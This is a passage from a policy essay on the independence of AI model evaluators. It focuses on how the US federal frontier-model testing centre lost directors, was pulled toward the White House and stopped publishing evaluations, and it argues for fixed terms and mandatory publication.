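The norms are voluntary, and whoever adopts them first has to pay for replications that competitors skip. Funders could fix this by making the norms a condition of their grants. Coefficient Giving could do so for much of the field, which is one advantage of a single dominant funder. But a replication team that learned the subject on the same forums might find every flaw in an experiment without asking whether it was worth doing, so funders would also have to pay people from outside the field, including some who find the subject misguided.

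### Public testers can lose their independence too

Moving the work into government doesn't guarantee independence. The Commerce Department's small centre for testing frontier models was founded as the US AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, relies on two former officials, who spoke anonymously, in reporting that the centre's officials had recently been told to answer informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there.

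The centre had already lost two directors. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted a few days in April. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes Washington Post reporting that the White House forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was fighting with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports instead that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Axios reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

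Burns's past at Anthropic was a fair concern, since he would have been testing his former employer's models. But if the Post's account is right, the White House objected because it was quarrelling with Anthropic, not because it was worried about conflicts of interest in general. A cooling-off rule that applied equally to every lab would have settled the matter before anyone hired him.

The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) attributes this to administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and says the centre had published more than 40 evaluations before June. The Standing is a little-known site, and its account of who gave the order needs better confirmation. The Associated Press confirms that publication stopped and that in August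 members of Congress began asking why.

Supporters of the new arrangement argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The centre needs money, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and less than half of what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI in October. There is also a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because hackers might learn from a report on how a model assists hacking.

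These events don't prove capture by the AI industry. The centre shifted away from publication, but the known pressure came from the White House, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre would still fail the same two tests as the private evaluators. Outsiders can't check unpublished results, and officials who control the centre's leadership and publications can suppress a finding without any lab's help.

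In June the House science committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish. To protect the centre's findings, it would also need to give the director a fixed term and require publication, with narrow exceptions for security. Labs can turn METR away, but they would find it harder to refuse inspectors with a legal right to enter. Private evaluators would still be worth funding, because a president can silence a federal office but has much less power over METR.
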